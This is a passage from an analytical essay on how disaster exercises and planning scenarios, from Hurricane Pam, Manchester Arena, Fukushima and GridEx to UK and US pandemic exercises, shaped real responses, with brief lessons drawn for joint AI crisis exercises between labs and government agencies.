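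Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana 13 months later, on 29 August 2005. It flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans and drove more than a million people from the region. The scenario had not predicted that floodwalls would collapse as well as overflow, and it greatly overestimated the death toll, which was 1,833 in the figure officials used for years and about 1,400 in a later recount by the National Hurricane Center. Pam's picture of the threat was still about as accurate as any planner could hope for.

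Pam was a planning exercise more than a drill. Participants split into groups to plan search and rescue, shelter, medical care and other tasks, and FEMA's contractor, Innovative Emergency Management, turned the results into a draft plan dated January 2005. Some of it was useful. The planners expected the state's Department of Wildlife and Fisheries to help lead boat rescues, and its crews were on the water within hours of the storm.

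The plan also called for hundreds of buses to move people from the places where the boats left them. In April 2005 Louisiana's transport secretary, Johnny Bradberry, signed a state emergency plan that made the transport department responsible for evacuation transport. The Senate's investigation, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), found that the department had done nothing to prepare for this role when Katrina struck. FEMA did not ask the federal transport department for buses until early on Wednesday, two days after landfall, while thousands of people waited at the Superdome and the convention centre.

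No one had settled who was in charge in Washington, either. The new National Response Plan allowed the homeland security secretary to appoint a "principal federal official" for a disaster, but this job overlapped with that of the coordinating officer the law already required. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House investigation's report, argued that Secretary Michael Chertoff should have made the appointment two days before Hurricane Katrina's landfall. He appointed FEMA's director, Michael Brown, the day after landfall. Brown disliked reporting to Chertoff and dealt directly with the White House.

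Both investigations criticised governments at every level for failing to follow up on Pam. FEMA had postponed some of the later workshops for lack of money, and the plan was still a draft when the storm came. The Senate committee recommended abolishing FEMA and replacing it with a stronger agency.

After the exercise, each organisation still had to commit money and staff to the job that the plan gave it, and nobody at Pam could make the others do that. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why another year was needed to turn the drafts into working plans. Bradberry had four months between signing and the storm, and he didn't need another workshop to find out who owned buses.

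### Manchester: an exercise that found the fault and one that helped

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. British emergency services already had a doctrine for such events, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). It tells police, fire and ambulance commanders to meet in one place, communicate clearly, coordinate, reach a joint understanding of the risks, and keep a common picture of events. These principles cover nearly everything a planner could want AI labs and agencies to agree on.

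Volume 2 of the public inquiry under Sir John Saunders, published in November 2022, describes how little of this happened. At 22:47 the force duty officer, the inspector in charge of Greater Manchester Police's control room, declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by gunmen moving through a crowd. The declaration divides the area into zones by danger level and determines which crews may enter each one. But the officer didn't tell the fire and ambulance services that Plato was in force. The inquiry found that the job gave one person too many tasks.

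The fire service's liaison officer, who had heard there might be a gunman and could not get through to the duty officer, sent crews to a fire station about three miles from the arena, further away than the meeting point the police had chosen. The crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. While casualties were still in the room where the bomb had gone off, only three paramedics entered it. Police and members of the public carried injured people out on railings and advertising boards. Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care.

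The liaison officer's caution made sense in the scenario the services had trained for most, a marauding attack in which unprotected crews might walk into gunfire. On the night, the only attacker was a bomber who was already dead. The shared scenario was reasonable, but under pressure the fire service gave it a lot of weight, which kept trained people with stretchers away from the casualties.

The services had also had warning of the problems in the control room. In May 2016 they rehearsed a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre in an exercise called Winchester Accord, and communication between the force duty officer and the other services broke down then too. Police officers knew the duty officer would have too much to do in a Plato attack, but a year later they had not fixed the problem.

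The city's hospitals fared much better. In March 2017, two months before the bombing, health staff took part in two exercises that used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates ran in real time and simulated a suicide bombing and gunmen at Manchester airport. Ambulance staff sent 187 imaginary patients to hospitals according to the plan, and the hospitals practised receiving them.

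Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to the terrorist attacks of 2017, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Thirty-six of those surveyed had taken part in a recent exercise. The table gives some of their answers.

| | Took part in an exercise (36) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Average rating of own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
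| Clear about own main role | 92% | 90% |
| Clear about team's role | 89% | 92% |
| Average rating of communication with outside organisations | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Of 18 such measures, only the difference in training is statistically significant, and it remains so after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but were no clearer about their roles and did not think they had performed better. Skryabina and colleagues suggest that experience and support from colleagues may explain why those who had not taken part did so well, and some interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended. If the benefits spread this way, comparing the two groups would understate them.

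The people interviewed were more enthusiastic. One doctor had kept operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries because of something learned in Socrates, and thought that this had changed the outcome. Staff had fixed problems with blood supplies in the weeks between the exercise and the bombing. Managers adopted the new plan on the night, although it was unfinished, because Socrates had given them confidence in it. One responder said, "The hospitals just knew they were going to take ten patients".

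The study's abstract calls this "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That seems overstated, because the survey was voluntary and asked people for opinions of their own work. The specific stories are better evidence than the ratings because each identifies a decision and a reason for it.

Tabletop exercises are the cheapest kind and the most likely to be used for AI, but they did worse in the survey than real-time ones. Among those who attended Socrates, a real-time exercise, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa, a tabletop. Only 13 respondents had attended Elsa, and eight of them had also been at Socrates. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, while most respondents did hands-on jobs. Still, earlier research that Skryabina and colleagues cite also found that practising under pressure reveals errors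 that discussion misses.

The city's hospitals may have done much better than its control rooms simply because their staff had an easier job, further from the danger. But the hospitals' plan also needed less communication. Each hospital had agreed beforehand how many patients it would take, so ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round asking who had beds. Plato required one overworked inspector to notify the other services during the emergency. The canteen experiment described earlier suggests having one party declare an emergency for everybody. Manchester suggests that this party also needs an automatic way to spread the news, or at least a deputy whose only job is to do so. A lab and an agency could go further and agree on actions that each will take without a call, such as preserving the logs.

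The hospitals were also lucky with the timing. One member of staff panicked at first, then found an action card and "fell into training mode", but wasn't sure this would have worked six months later.

### Fukushima: what the operator and the regulator agreed to leave out

Planners in New Orleans and Manchester had imagined roughly the disaster that later happened. The operator and regulators of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had agreed that they did not need to consider the kind of disaster that happened there.

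On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, known as NAIIC, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made.

Much of the reason was that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the safety guidelines, had told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. The commission then asked the companies to write the justification for this, so the official guidance they later consulted partly contained their own argument.

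NAIIC found that the regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total power failure. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for further study and did not build defences against a wave of that size.

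Secrecy also helped preserve the agreement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site, including its power. American officials briefed Japan's nuclear regulator on these measures, but the regulator did not tell the companies about them. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed on the information and TEPCO had acted on it. If a security agency learned of a new way to steal AI models and told only a testing centre, it would risk the same result.

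The Fukushima report supports the explanation that TEPCO feared admitting the danger would interrupt the running of its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, and that the regulators, who were also supposed to promote nuclear power, let the companies influence the rules. People in any country with the same incentives could have done the same. In the foreword to the English version, Kurokawa instead blamed Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority, which would make Fukushima something like groupthink on a national scale. But a devil's advocate would not have helped much, because the participants had reasons to ignore objections.

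Because the threat picture left out the worst case, nobody had assigned good response roles for it. NAIIC found that the national nuclear drills did not seriously rehearse a severe accident. The government and TEPCO were supposed to coordinate from a centre about five kilometres from the plant. But the earthquake damaged the centre's power and communications, it had no proper protection against radiation, and its staff had to leave. The prime minister's office began dealing directly with TEPCO and the plant, which further blurred the lines of command.

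### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people more than they guide them, such as plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war or to clean up a huge oil spill in open water. The writers usually aren't lying, but they have to plan for something nobody has ever done successfully, so they liken it to something people do all the time. For instance, they compare an evacuation before a nuclear war to an unusually busy holiday weekend.

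Before the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in 1989, oil companies in Alaska had an approved plan for a spill of about that size. Clean-up crews recovered only a small part of the oil. The plan had already served its other purpose, which was to let the authorities and the companies say that tankers could sail safely.

Clarke's example of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is closer to the problem of agreeing on roles. The plant needed an evacuation plan, but the county government concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part. The power company wrote a plan anyway, assigning its own employees jobs such as directing traffic. The plant never opened commercially. The company's written plan could not replace the police, and the county had enough power to make that obvious before an accident.

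Clarke's label doesn't fit every plan that fails, or every plan for something new. The casualty plan in Manchester was an unfinished draft for an event that the city's hospitals had never faced, and it worked. Its planners had sent imaginary patients through the system and found out how many each hospital could treat. No such test supports an AI plan in which a group of companies will "contain" a model running on stolen copies of its weights, and the people who write such a plan should explain what they are comparing containment to. The comparison may be to blocking an email worm, which companies do often but never completely.

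### GridEx: the closest parallel

Every two years, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) hosts GridEx, in which North America's electricity industry rehearses its response to a combined cyber and physical attack. GridEx has nearly the same kinds of participants as a joint exercise on AI would need. Private companies own most of the equipment, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which runs E-ISAC, writes and enforces their reliability standards. Government security agencies know most about the foreign states that might attack the companies.

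NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff so that a company can tell the centre about a problem without reporting itself. Otherwise, companies might hide their weaknesses from the body that can fine them. An AI regulator that hosted an exercise would need a similar separation.

GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by a tabletop exercise for executives and officials the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). APPA later noted that NERC's public report, released on 2 March 2026, covers both parts of the exercise and includes improvements planned for 2027.

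In one scenario, drones attacked the switchyard of a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants could easily agree on the danger, but several agencies had issued guidance on drones and it was unclear what a power company could legally do about one. Utility Dive, a trade news site, explains that the Federal Aviation Administration treats drones like any other aircraft and, with very few exceptions, doesn't allow them to be brought down. Companies therefore tend to act on drones "only after they are safely on the ground, which is often too late", in the words of a NERC vice president. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, a trade article, adds that the Department of Homeland Security had already published guidance on detection technology, which hadn't settled the question.

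This was a useful finding because refining their response would not have given the companies the right to carry it out. NERC could not give them that right either, so it recommended that the US and Canadian governments identify legally available technology and clarify what help companies would get. A similar AI exercise might find that a cloud provider isn't sure whether it may shut down a customer's account when an intelligence agency asks it to by phone.

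The subject became more pressing when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the report came out. The Department of Homeland Security reportedly urged energy companies to tighten security. A defence law signed in December 2025 had already given state and local police more power to deal with drones, which should help, though companies still have to wait for the police.

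The industry has carried out some of the recommendations of earlier rounds, mainly those that the organisers could act on themselves. Earlier reports had called for wider participation, and participation rose. The E-ISAC also produced a smaller version of the exercise, "GridEx-in-a-Box", for utilities with few staff. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) describes it as two short scenarios from which a utility can pick the events that suit it.

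Recommendations that depend on several organisations seem to remain unresolved for longer. After GridEx VII in 2023, the executive tabletop's recommendations included ways to keep voice and data links working and better coordination between governments and industry in a large crisis. The E-ISAC was preparing an action plan, and its head, Manny Cancel, told reporters that lessons were of no use unless people put them into practice, Daily Energy Insider reported. Two years later, in its lessons from GridEx VIII, NERC again recommended better communication in a large emergency. This time it named the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which industry leaders deal with the government, and the reliability coordinators, the control centres that monitor the grid in each region. It also wanted military bases and power companies to develop a shared understanding of which electricity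 supplies the bases depend on.

A recommendation may be repeated even if people acted on it the first time, because a harder scenario can overload a link they have improved. But after eight rounds, one would hope that grid operators and the people who represent the grid to the government could reliably reach each other.

The industry has done better with lessons from real storms. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, reported that the grid came through extreme cold in early 2026 without significant disruption. It credited recommendations from its reviews of earlier winter storms and emergency orders from the energy secretary. FERC was judging its own reviews, so its account deserves some scepticism, but the difference from GridEx is still suggestive. After hundreds of Texans died in the winter storm of February 2021, regulators turned some of the reviews' recommendations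 into binding standards. Recommendations from exercises usually aren't prompted by deaths and have no legal force.

### The National Planning Scenarios

GridEx gets a new scenario every two years, but the United States once tried a fixed set that federal, state and local agencies were all meant to use for planning and exercises. After the attacks of 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council and other federal agencies wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios, completed in the mid-2000s. The scenarios included a nuclear bomb in a city, an anthrax attack, a cyberattack, an earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

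Planners worked out what tasks a response to each scenario would involve, then what capabilities an organisation would need to perform them, which produced the Target Capabilities List. The scenarios were not meant to be forecasts, and a town that would never face a nuclear bomb could still use the list to see what it lacked. In principle, this is a sensible way to get from scenarios to roles.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the list of capabilities was skewed because twelve of the fifteen scenarios involved terrorism. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had looked into the same complaint in 2005 and found that most of the capabilities would also be useful in natural disasters and accidents. A field hospital, for example, can treat people hurt by a bomb or an earthquake. The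 emphasis on terrorism may therefore have done less harm to the list than to local officials' picture of the threats, because it showed thousands of them what their government was worried about. Hurricane Katrina struck a few months after the scenarios, which included a major hurricane, first went out to the states. This suggests that including a danger in the set did little by itself.

The fifteen scenarios were also unwieldy, so by 2008 federal planners had grouped them into eight sets. In March 2011 President Obama replaced the directive behind the system with Presidential Policy Directive 8, which called for planning around capabilities that would be useful against any kind of hazard. That autumn a new list of "core capabilities" replaced the old list. States and cities now assess their own threats and write scenarios to suit them.

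Mengesha and colleagues argue that the fixed set of scenarios went on shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed. That criticism is a little harsh, since the government retired both within about six years of finishing them. Six years was acceptable for scenarios about earthquakes and chemical attacks, which don't change much. Scenarios about AI would go out of date much faster, as the OECD's scenarios for 2030 have already begun to, so they would need someone responsible for updating them and a date for the next revision from the start. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their own library of AI scenarios, which they want governments to revisit whenever agreed warning signs appear.

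The newer American system also has a drawback. A city on the Gulf Coast can now plan for hurricanes and one in California for earthquakes, which is an improvement for both. But if an attack hit computer systems used in both cities, their officials would have prepared for different emergencies and would have to find out during this one what the others expected of them.

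## Pandemic exercises compared with Covid-19

In November 2011, a few months after the US government gave up its fixed set of planning scenarios, the UK's health department published a pandemic strategy based on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the strategy too, and officials repeatedly rehearsed influenza pandemics. The strategy was still in force when Covid-19, a different disease, arrived in 2020.

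Most of the evidence comes from the UK's public inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her team called 68 witnesses for the report and could compel officials to hand over documents, many of them written years before Covid-19.

### Two scenarios for infectious disease

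UK departments plan for emergencies from a common list of reasonable worst-case scenarios. Before the pandemic, only two of these concerned infectious diseases in people. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza, which officials modelled on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus. Hallett gives the figures from three editions of the national risk assessment, where "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

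| Edition | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 was over 225,000. That is more than a thousand times the toll in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, and a little over a quarter of the toll in the one for influenza. No scenario described a new disease other than influenza that killed people on a similar scale. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every large pandemic.

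The influenza figure of 820,000 deaths assumes that half the population, or 32.8 million people, falls ill and 2.5 per cent of them die. Officials did not account for government efforts to slow the virus, because they thought the effect would depend too much on the particular virus. For the emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring it under control. Government actions therefore made little difference in either scenario, but they mattered a great deal for Covid-19, which was hard to stop but possible to slow.

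Scientists had warned against reading too much into these numbers. The expert committee whose 2013 advice informed them thought another outbreak like SARS was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The risk assessment gave a figure of 200 deaths. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had also worried that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

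Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS as a reassurance. The inquiry asked the government for the plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed. Her team did obtain an interim SARS plan that one health agency wrote in 2003, and a 2014 plan for MERS, a related coronavirus, that another agency had marked as internal.

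Other governments in the UK then copied the assessment. Scotland published its own in 2018, but the main change for pandemics was to replace the UK's population figures with Scottish ones. Wales and Northern Ireland relied on the UK version. The four governments' agreement about the threat was therefore almost no evidence that the assessment was right.

### Planning to cope with the deaths

According to the 2011 strategy, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new influenza virus abroad or on its arrival in the UK, and local restrictions would probably not delay its spread much. Planners were to aim to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives, and would use legal compulsion only as a last resort. Hallett writes that when officials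 said before 2020 that the UK was well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the pandemic, called this strategy "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic". He had been responsible for it for 18 months before Covid-19 and had an obvious interest in blaming what he inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when everything else has failed.

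The pessimism was reasonable for influenza, because a person with influenza typically infects others within about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate their contacts. The mistake was applying the same assumption to diseases that spread more slowly. John Edmunds, who models epidemics, told the inquiry that prevention was neglected because in the worst-case scenario nobody did much to stop the virus.

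The scenario also determined which jobs went unassigned. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said it was never the agency's plan to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. For dangerous new infections, the agency used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. A minister told that the country could trace contacts on a large scale might have expected far more. In 2020 the government had to build a national testing and tracing system from scratch during the emergency.

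### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the UK government spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships through which local services plan for emergencies). The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario was set in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths expected.

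The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from the exercise. Their main conclusion was that the UK's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand fast enough. Organisations had planned separately, and some people relied on their memories of swine flu instead of looking at the plans. The organisers also noted that hospitals intended to make room by moving patients into social care, which would need much more support to take them.

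These findings largely applied to Covid-19, even though they came from an exercise about a different disease, because a care home with too few staff has the same problem whichever virus is spreading. In the month from 17 March 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, and they were not required to test all of them first until mid-April. Other exercises and reviews also found gaps, but officials had closed few of them by early 2020.

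| Gap | Where it came up | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and care homes could not expand quickly | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Planning unfinished |
| Nobody knew how to quarantine thousands of people | Health department's board, 2016 | Work on hold |
| Staff would need more protective equipment | Scottish exercises Silver Swan (2016) and Iris (2018) | National stockpile, but local shortages |
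| Agencies at ports had no agreed division of work | Public Health England review, 2017 | Joint programme agreed in November 2019, unfinished |
| Emergency legislation was not ready | Work plan after Cygnus, 2017 | Draft bill finished |

The draft bill became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in a few days in March 2020. A small team of lawyers can finish a bill without waiting for others to hire staff or find money. As with GridEx, recommendations that needed several organisations to act tended to stall.

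### Why so little followed

According to Hallett's account of the follow-up to Cygnus, the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza with a subcommittee of the National Security Council in February 2017. The members agreed that planners should use scenarios covering different kinds of pandemic, and that officials should look at keeping non-essential workers at home and at more radical ways to slow transmission. Three years later, the UK turned out to lack much the same things. But the minutes do not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country could not cope.

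The subcommittee created a new body, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, to do the work. Two months later, officials drew up the board's work plan and left out all three ideas. Hallett does not establish why. The board's title may have narrowed its focus, since testing several kinds of pandemic does not fit easily with a remit for influenza.

The subcommittee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the board was already running late before those preparations took priority. Hancock told the inquiry that the existence of a board with resources to deal with the problem had reassured him.

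Few of the outsiders with the strongest reason to ask what had happened to the exercise's recommendations knew enough to do so. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums had taken part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, saw the findings only after another body went to court in 2020. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home companies could not learn from them either, although the findings on hospitals and care homes concerned them directly. The organisers had put all the forums on the report's distribution list, so its limited circulation was probably due more to carelessness and official habit than to a cover-up.

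### Exercise Alice

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials in England rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which kills about a third of the people diagnosed with it. Participants in the rehearsal, called Exercise Alice, asked for a study of how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a better system for tracking patients' contacts.

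Alice was too small to count as a rehearsal for Covid-19. It concerned an outbreak in hospitals and among travellers, not a pandemic, and before 2020 no exercise anywhere in the UK had covered a pandemic of a disease other than influenza. But its participants had identified the right questions. The health department paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods to save staff time and had not resumed it by 2020. Hallett found that nobody in the department or at Public Health England had compared Alice with Cygnus and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

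Councils took no part in Exercise Alice, and the Local Government Association learned of it only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. The association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

Reuters reported in 2020 that on 17 December 2019 about two dozen South Korean specialists had worked through a scenario in which a family developed pneumonia after a trip to China. They devised a way to test for an unknown coronavirus and were using it within weeks. The timing was lucky, and Korea had other advantages, because the government had already rewritten its laws and expanded testing after the 2015 MERS outbreak. But the specialists had chosen a scenario that their recent experience made plausible. British officials had read about the same outbreak and might have chosen a similar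 scenario, but did not.

### Groupthink, or a full agenda

Hallett writes in her summary that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received. She is more cautious in her chapter on advice, where she lists groupthink among the things that "may have" affected it. Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, attributed the concentration on influenza to a "shared belief". He also thought British officials had been too confident in their own expertise to look closely at countries like South Korea.

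A shared belief isn't necessarily groupthink, and people in the system did express doubts. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Nobody silenced him, but his colleagues seem to have agreed politely and done little.

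The scientists' evidence suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that the expert committees kept to the agendas ministers and officials set for them. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses, said there was no encouragement to look beyond the questions it received. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said its members had no time to consider the unexpected and that she had assumed other groups were covering the rest. The chairman of the vaccination committee could not recall the department asking it about pandemics other than influenza. Jonathan Van-Tam, an earlier chairman of Horby's committee, defended the arrangement, arguing that a government committee exists to answer the questions put to it.

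If Barclay's experience was typical, several committees each had part of the answer, and no one had the job of putting the parts together. This problem resembled a hidden profile more than groupthink, a theory that laboratory tests have only partly supported.

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Hallett recommends "red teams", groups from outside government who challenge its plans and evidence. They would help when nobody questions a belief, but Walport's experience suggests that a good objection can also fail because nobody has to answer it. Whitty proposed that experts spend about a fifth of their time on subjects the government hasn't asked about, and Hallett agreed that they need this freedom.

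*Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two Dutch simulations of a bird flu outbreak in 2024, with 22 and 19 experts. Biomedical scientists and experts on society and the economy first drafted their advice in separate teams. The teams disagreed about how urgent the situation was and wrote different best-case and worst-case scenarios. They then worked in mixed groups, which exposed each discipline's blind spots, particularly in long arguments over closing schools. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether this process improved the final advice. But if the experts had started with a joint scenario, their differences might not have appeared.

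### The case for the planners

Whitty told the inquiry that influenza had been the greatest predictable threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. By Hallett's figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people worldwide and four more influenza pandemics followed before 2010, while SARS killed 774 people and MERS had killed 866. On that record, a government that could prepare properly for only one pandemic should have chosen influenza over a coronavirus.

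Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessment, argued that no government can plan for everything. Her unit did not have enough staff to write several scenarios for every risk, so it tried to identify capabilities that officials could adapt. This principle is sound and resembles the one behind the American planning system. It failed because nobody had tested whether the capabilities chosen for influenza would work against a disease whose spread could be slowed, and because the list left out the most important capabilities, such as mass testing.

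Some preparations were useful, including the draft bill and the protective equipment that the health service had stockpiled for influenza. The health department's top official said that the country never ran out, although some hospitals and care homes did. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that preparing for Brexit had made the government "match fit", partly because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to other work.

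Nobody can test Hallett's claim that the UK would have been "far better prepared" had officials followed the lessons of past exercises, and it is fair to object that the claim relies on hindsight. People running an inquiry already know which warnings mattered, and they read them without the hundreds of others that competed for attention. This objection applies less to her findings about the scenarios. Hine's warning dates from 2010 and Walport's from 2013, and the prime minister's own subcommittee asked for several kinds of pandemic scenario in 2017. Hallett could see without hindsight that officials had not done what ministers had agreed.

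### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a large influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, just before the pandemic. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many tribes, local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

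In March 2020 The New York Times published the draft after-action report, dated October 2019. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response, but participants found that it had neither clear authority nor enough money to do so. Officials were confused about how HHS, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security should divide the work. States had trouble getting supplies from the federal government, partly because they weren't sure how to ask for them.

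Many of these problems recurred within months, during the Covid-19 response. HHS led at first, but Vice President Mike Pence took charge of the White House task force at the end of February 2020, and in mid-March the White House made FEMA responsible for operations. States bid against each other, and sometimes against the federal government, for masks and ventilators. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk federal programmes, partly because roles were still unclear.

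The resemblance isn't complete, because people in the exercise were confused about a plan that stayed the same, whereas in 2020 the White House also kept changing who was in charge. Officials also had very little time to act on the findings, since the first cases appeared in China about two months after the draft. But Crimson Contagion, like Cygnus, exposed real weaknesses in how responsibilities were divided, even though both simulated a different disease. Exercises based on the wrong scenario seem to be more useful for testing roles than for learning what the threat is. Even then, they test only the roles that the scenario calls for. Cygnus didn't expose the fact that the UK had no one to run mass testing, because the planners didn't expect to need it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic.

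Writing in *Nature* in August 2020, the journalists Amy Maxmen and Jeff Tollefson pointed out a different omission. They reviewed two decades of American pandemic exercises and found that the designers had foreseen leaky travel bans, a scramble for vaccines and quarrels between state and federal leaders. The designers had not modelled a president who obstructed the response or a White House that sidelined its own public health agency.

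The omission is understandable, since few officials would attend an exercise in which their own president was the problem, and fewer would fund one. The same would be true of an AI exercise in which a lab's chief executive overrules the safety staff, or a minister tells a regulator to keep quiet. If the organisers leave such leaders out, participants will learn who should act but not what to do when that person refuses.

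### Pegasus and the promises since

Hallett's recommendations address most of these failures. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK's four governments should stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, as well as how to prevent each emergency. They should bring in red teams and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. They should publish the findings within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it.

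All four governments have responded, the UK Government in January 2025. In a later implementation update, the UK Government says it is monitoring its commitments. The 2022 edition of the risk assessment already had more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, replaced the 2011 influenza strategy.

Exercise Pegasus was the first UK-wide rehearsal on this scale since Cygnus nine years earlier. On three days in September and October 2025, participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The three days covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. Cygnus had skipped the first two stages by starting in the seventh week of its pandemic.

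Pegasus also involved more of the people Cygnus had left out. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. Local forums had already helped shape the scenario through a smaller tabletop exercise, Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* says that 17 of them gave feedback, including complaints about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Scotland planned to use Pegasus to test a pandemic plan for social care, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025).

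Pegasus again used a single disease. Ministers say the lessons will apply to many others, and the 2011 strategy expressed similar hopes for influenza planning. An exercise has to pick some disease, so this matters less than whether officials go on to plan for others. Using an enterovirus rather than influenza or a coronavirus helps, because it makes the scenario harder to treat as a forecast.

Publication has been slow. A minister told the Lords in January 2026 that a recovery phase would follow in the summer and a report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government put early findings into its new strategy, but the full report was due more than a year after the last of the three main days. If the three months run from the end of the recovery phase, the delay is modest. Councils and care homes that need to know what went wrong in October 2025 still face much the same problem as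 before, although this time there is a public promise to publish.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has begun its own series of exercises. In April 2025 it held Exercise Polaris, in which more than 15 countries responded to a fictional virus, according to WHO (2025). The exercise tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for sharing emergency staff and coordinating between countries. Mike Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, concluded that countries were "collectively more ready than we were", though this was the WHO's assessment of its own exercise, made as soon as it ended.

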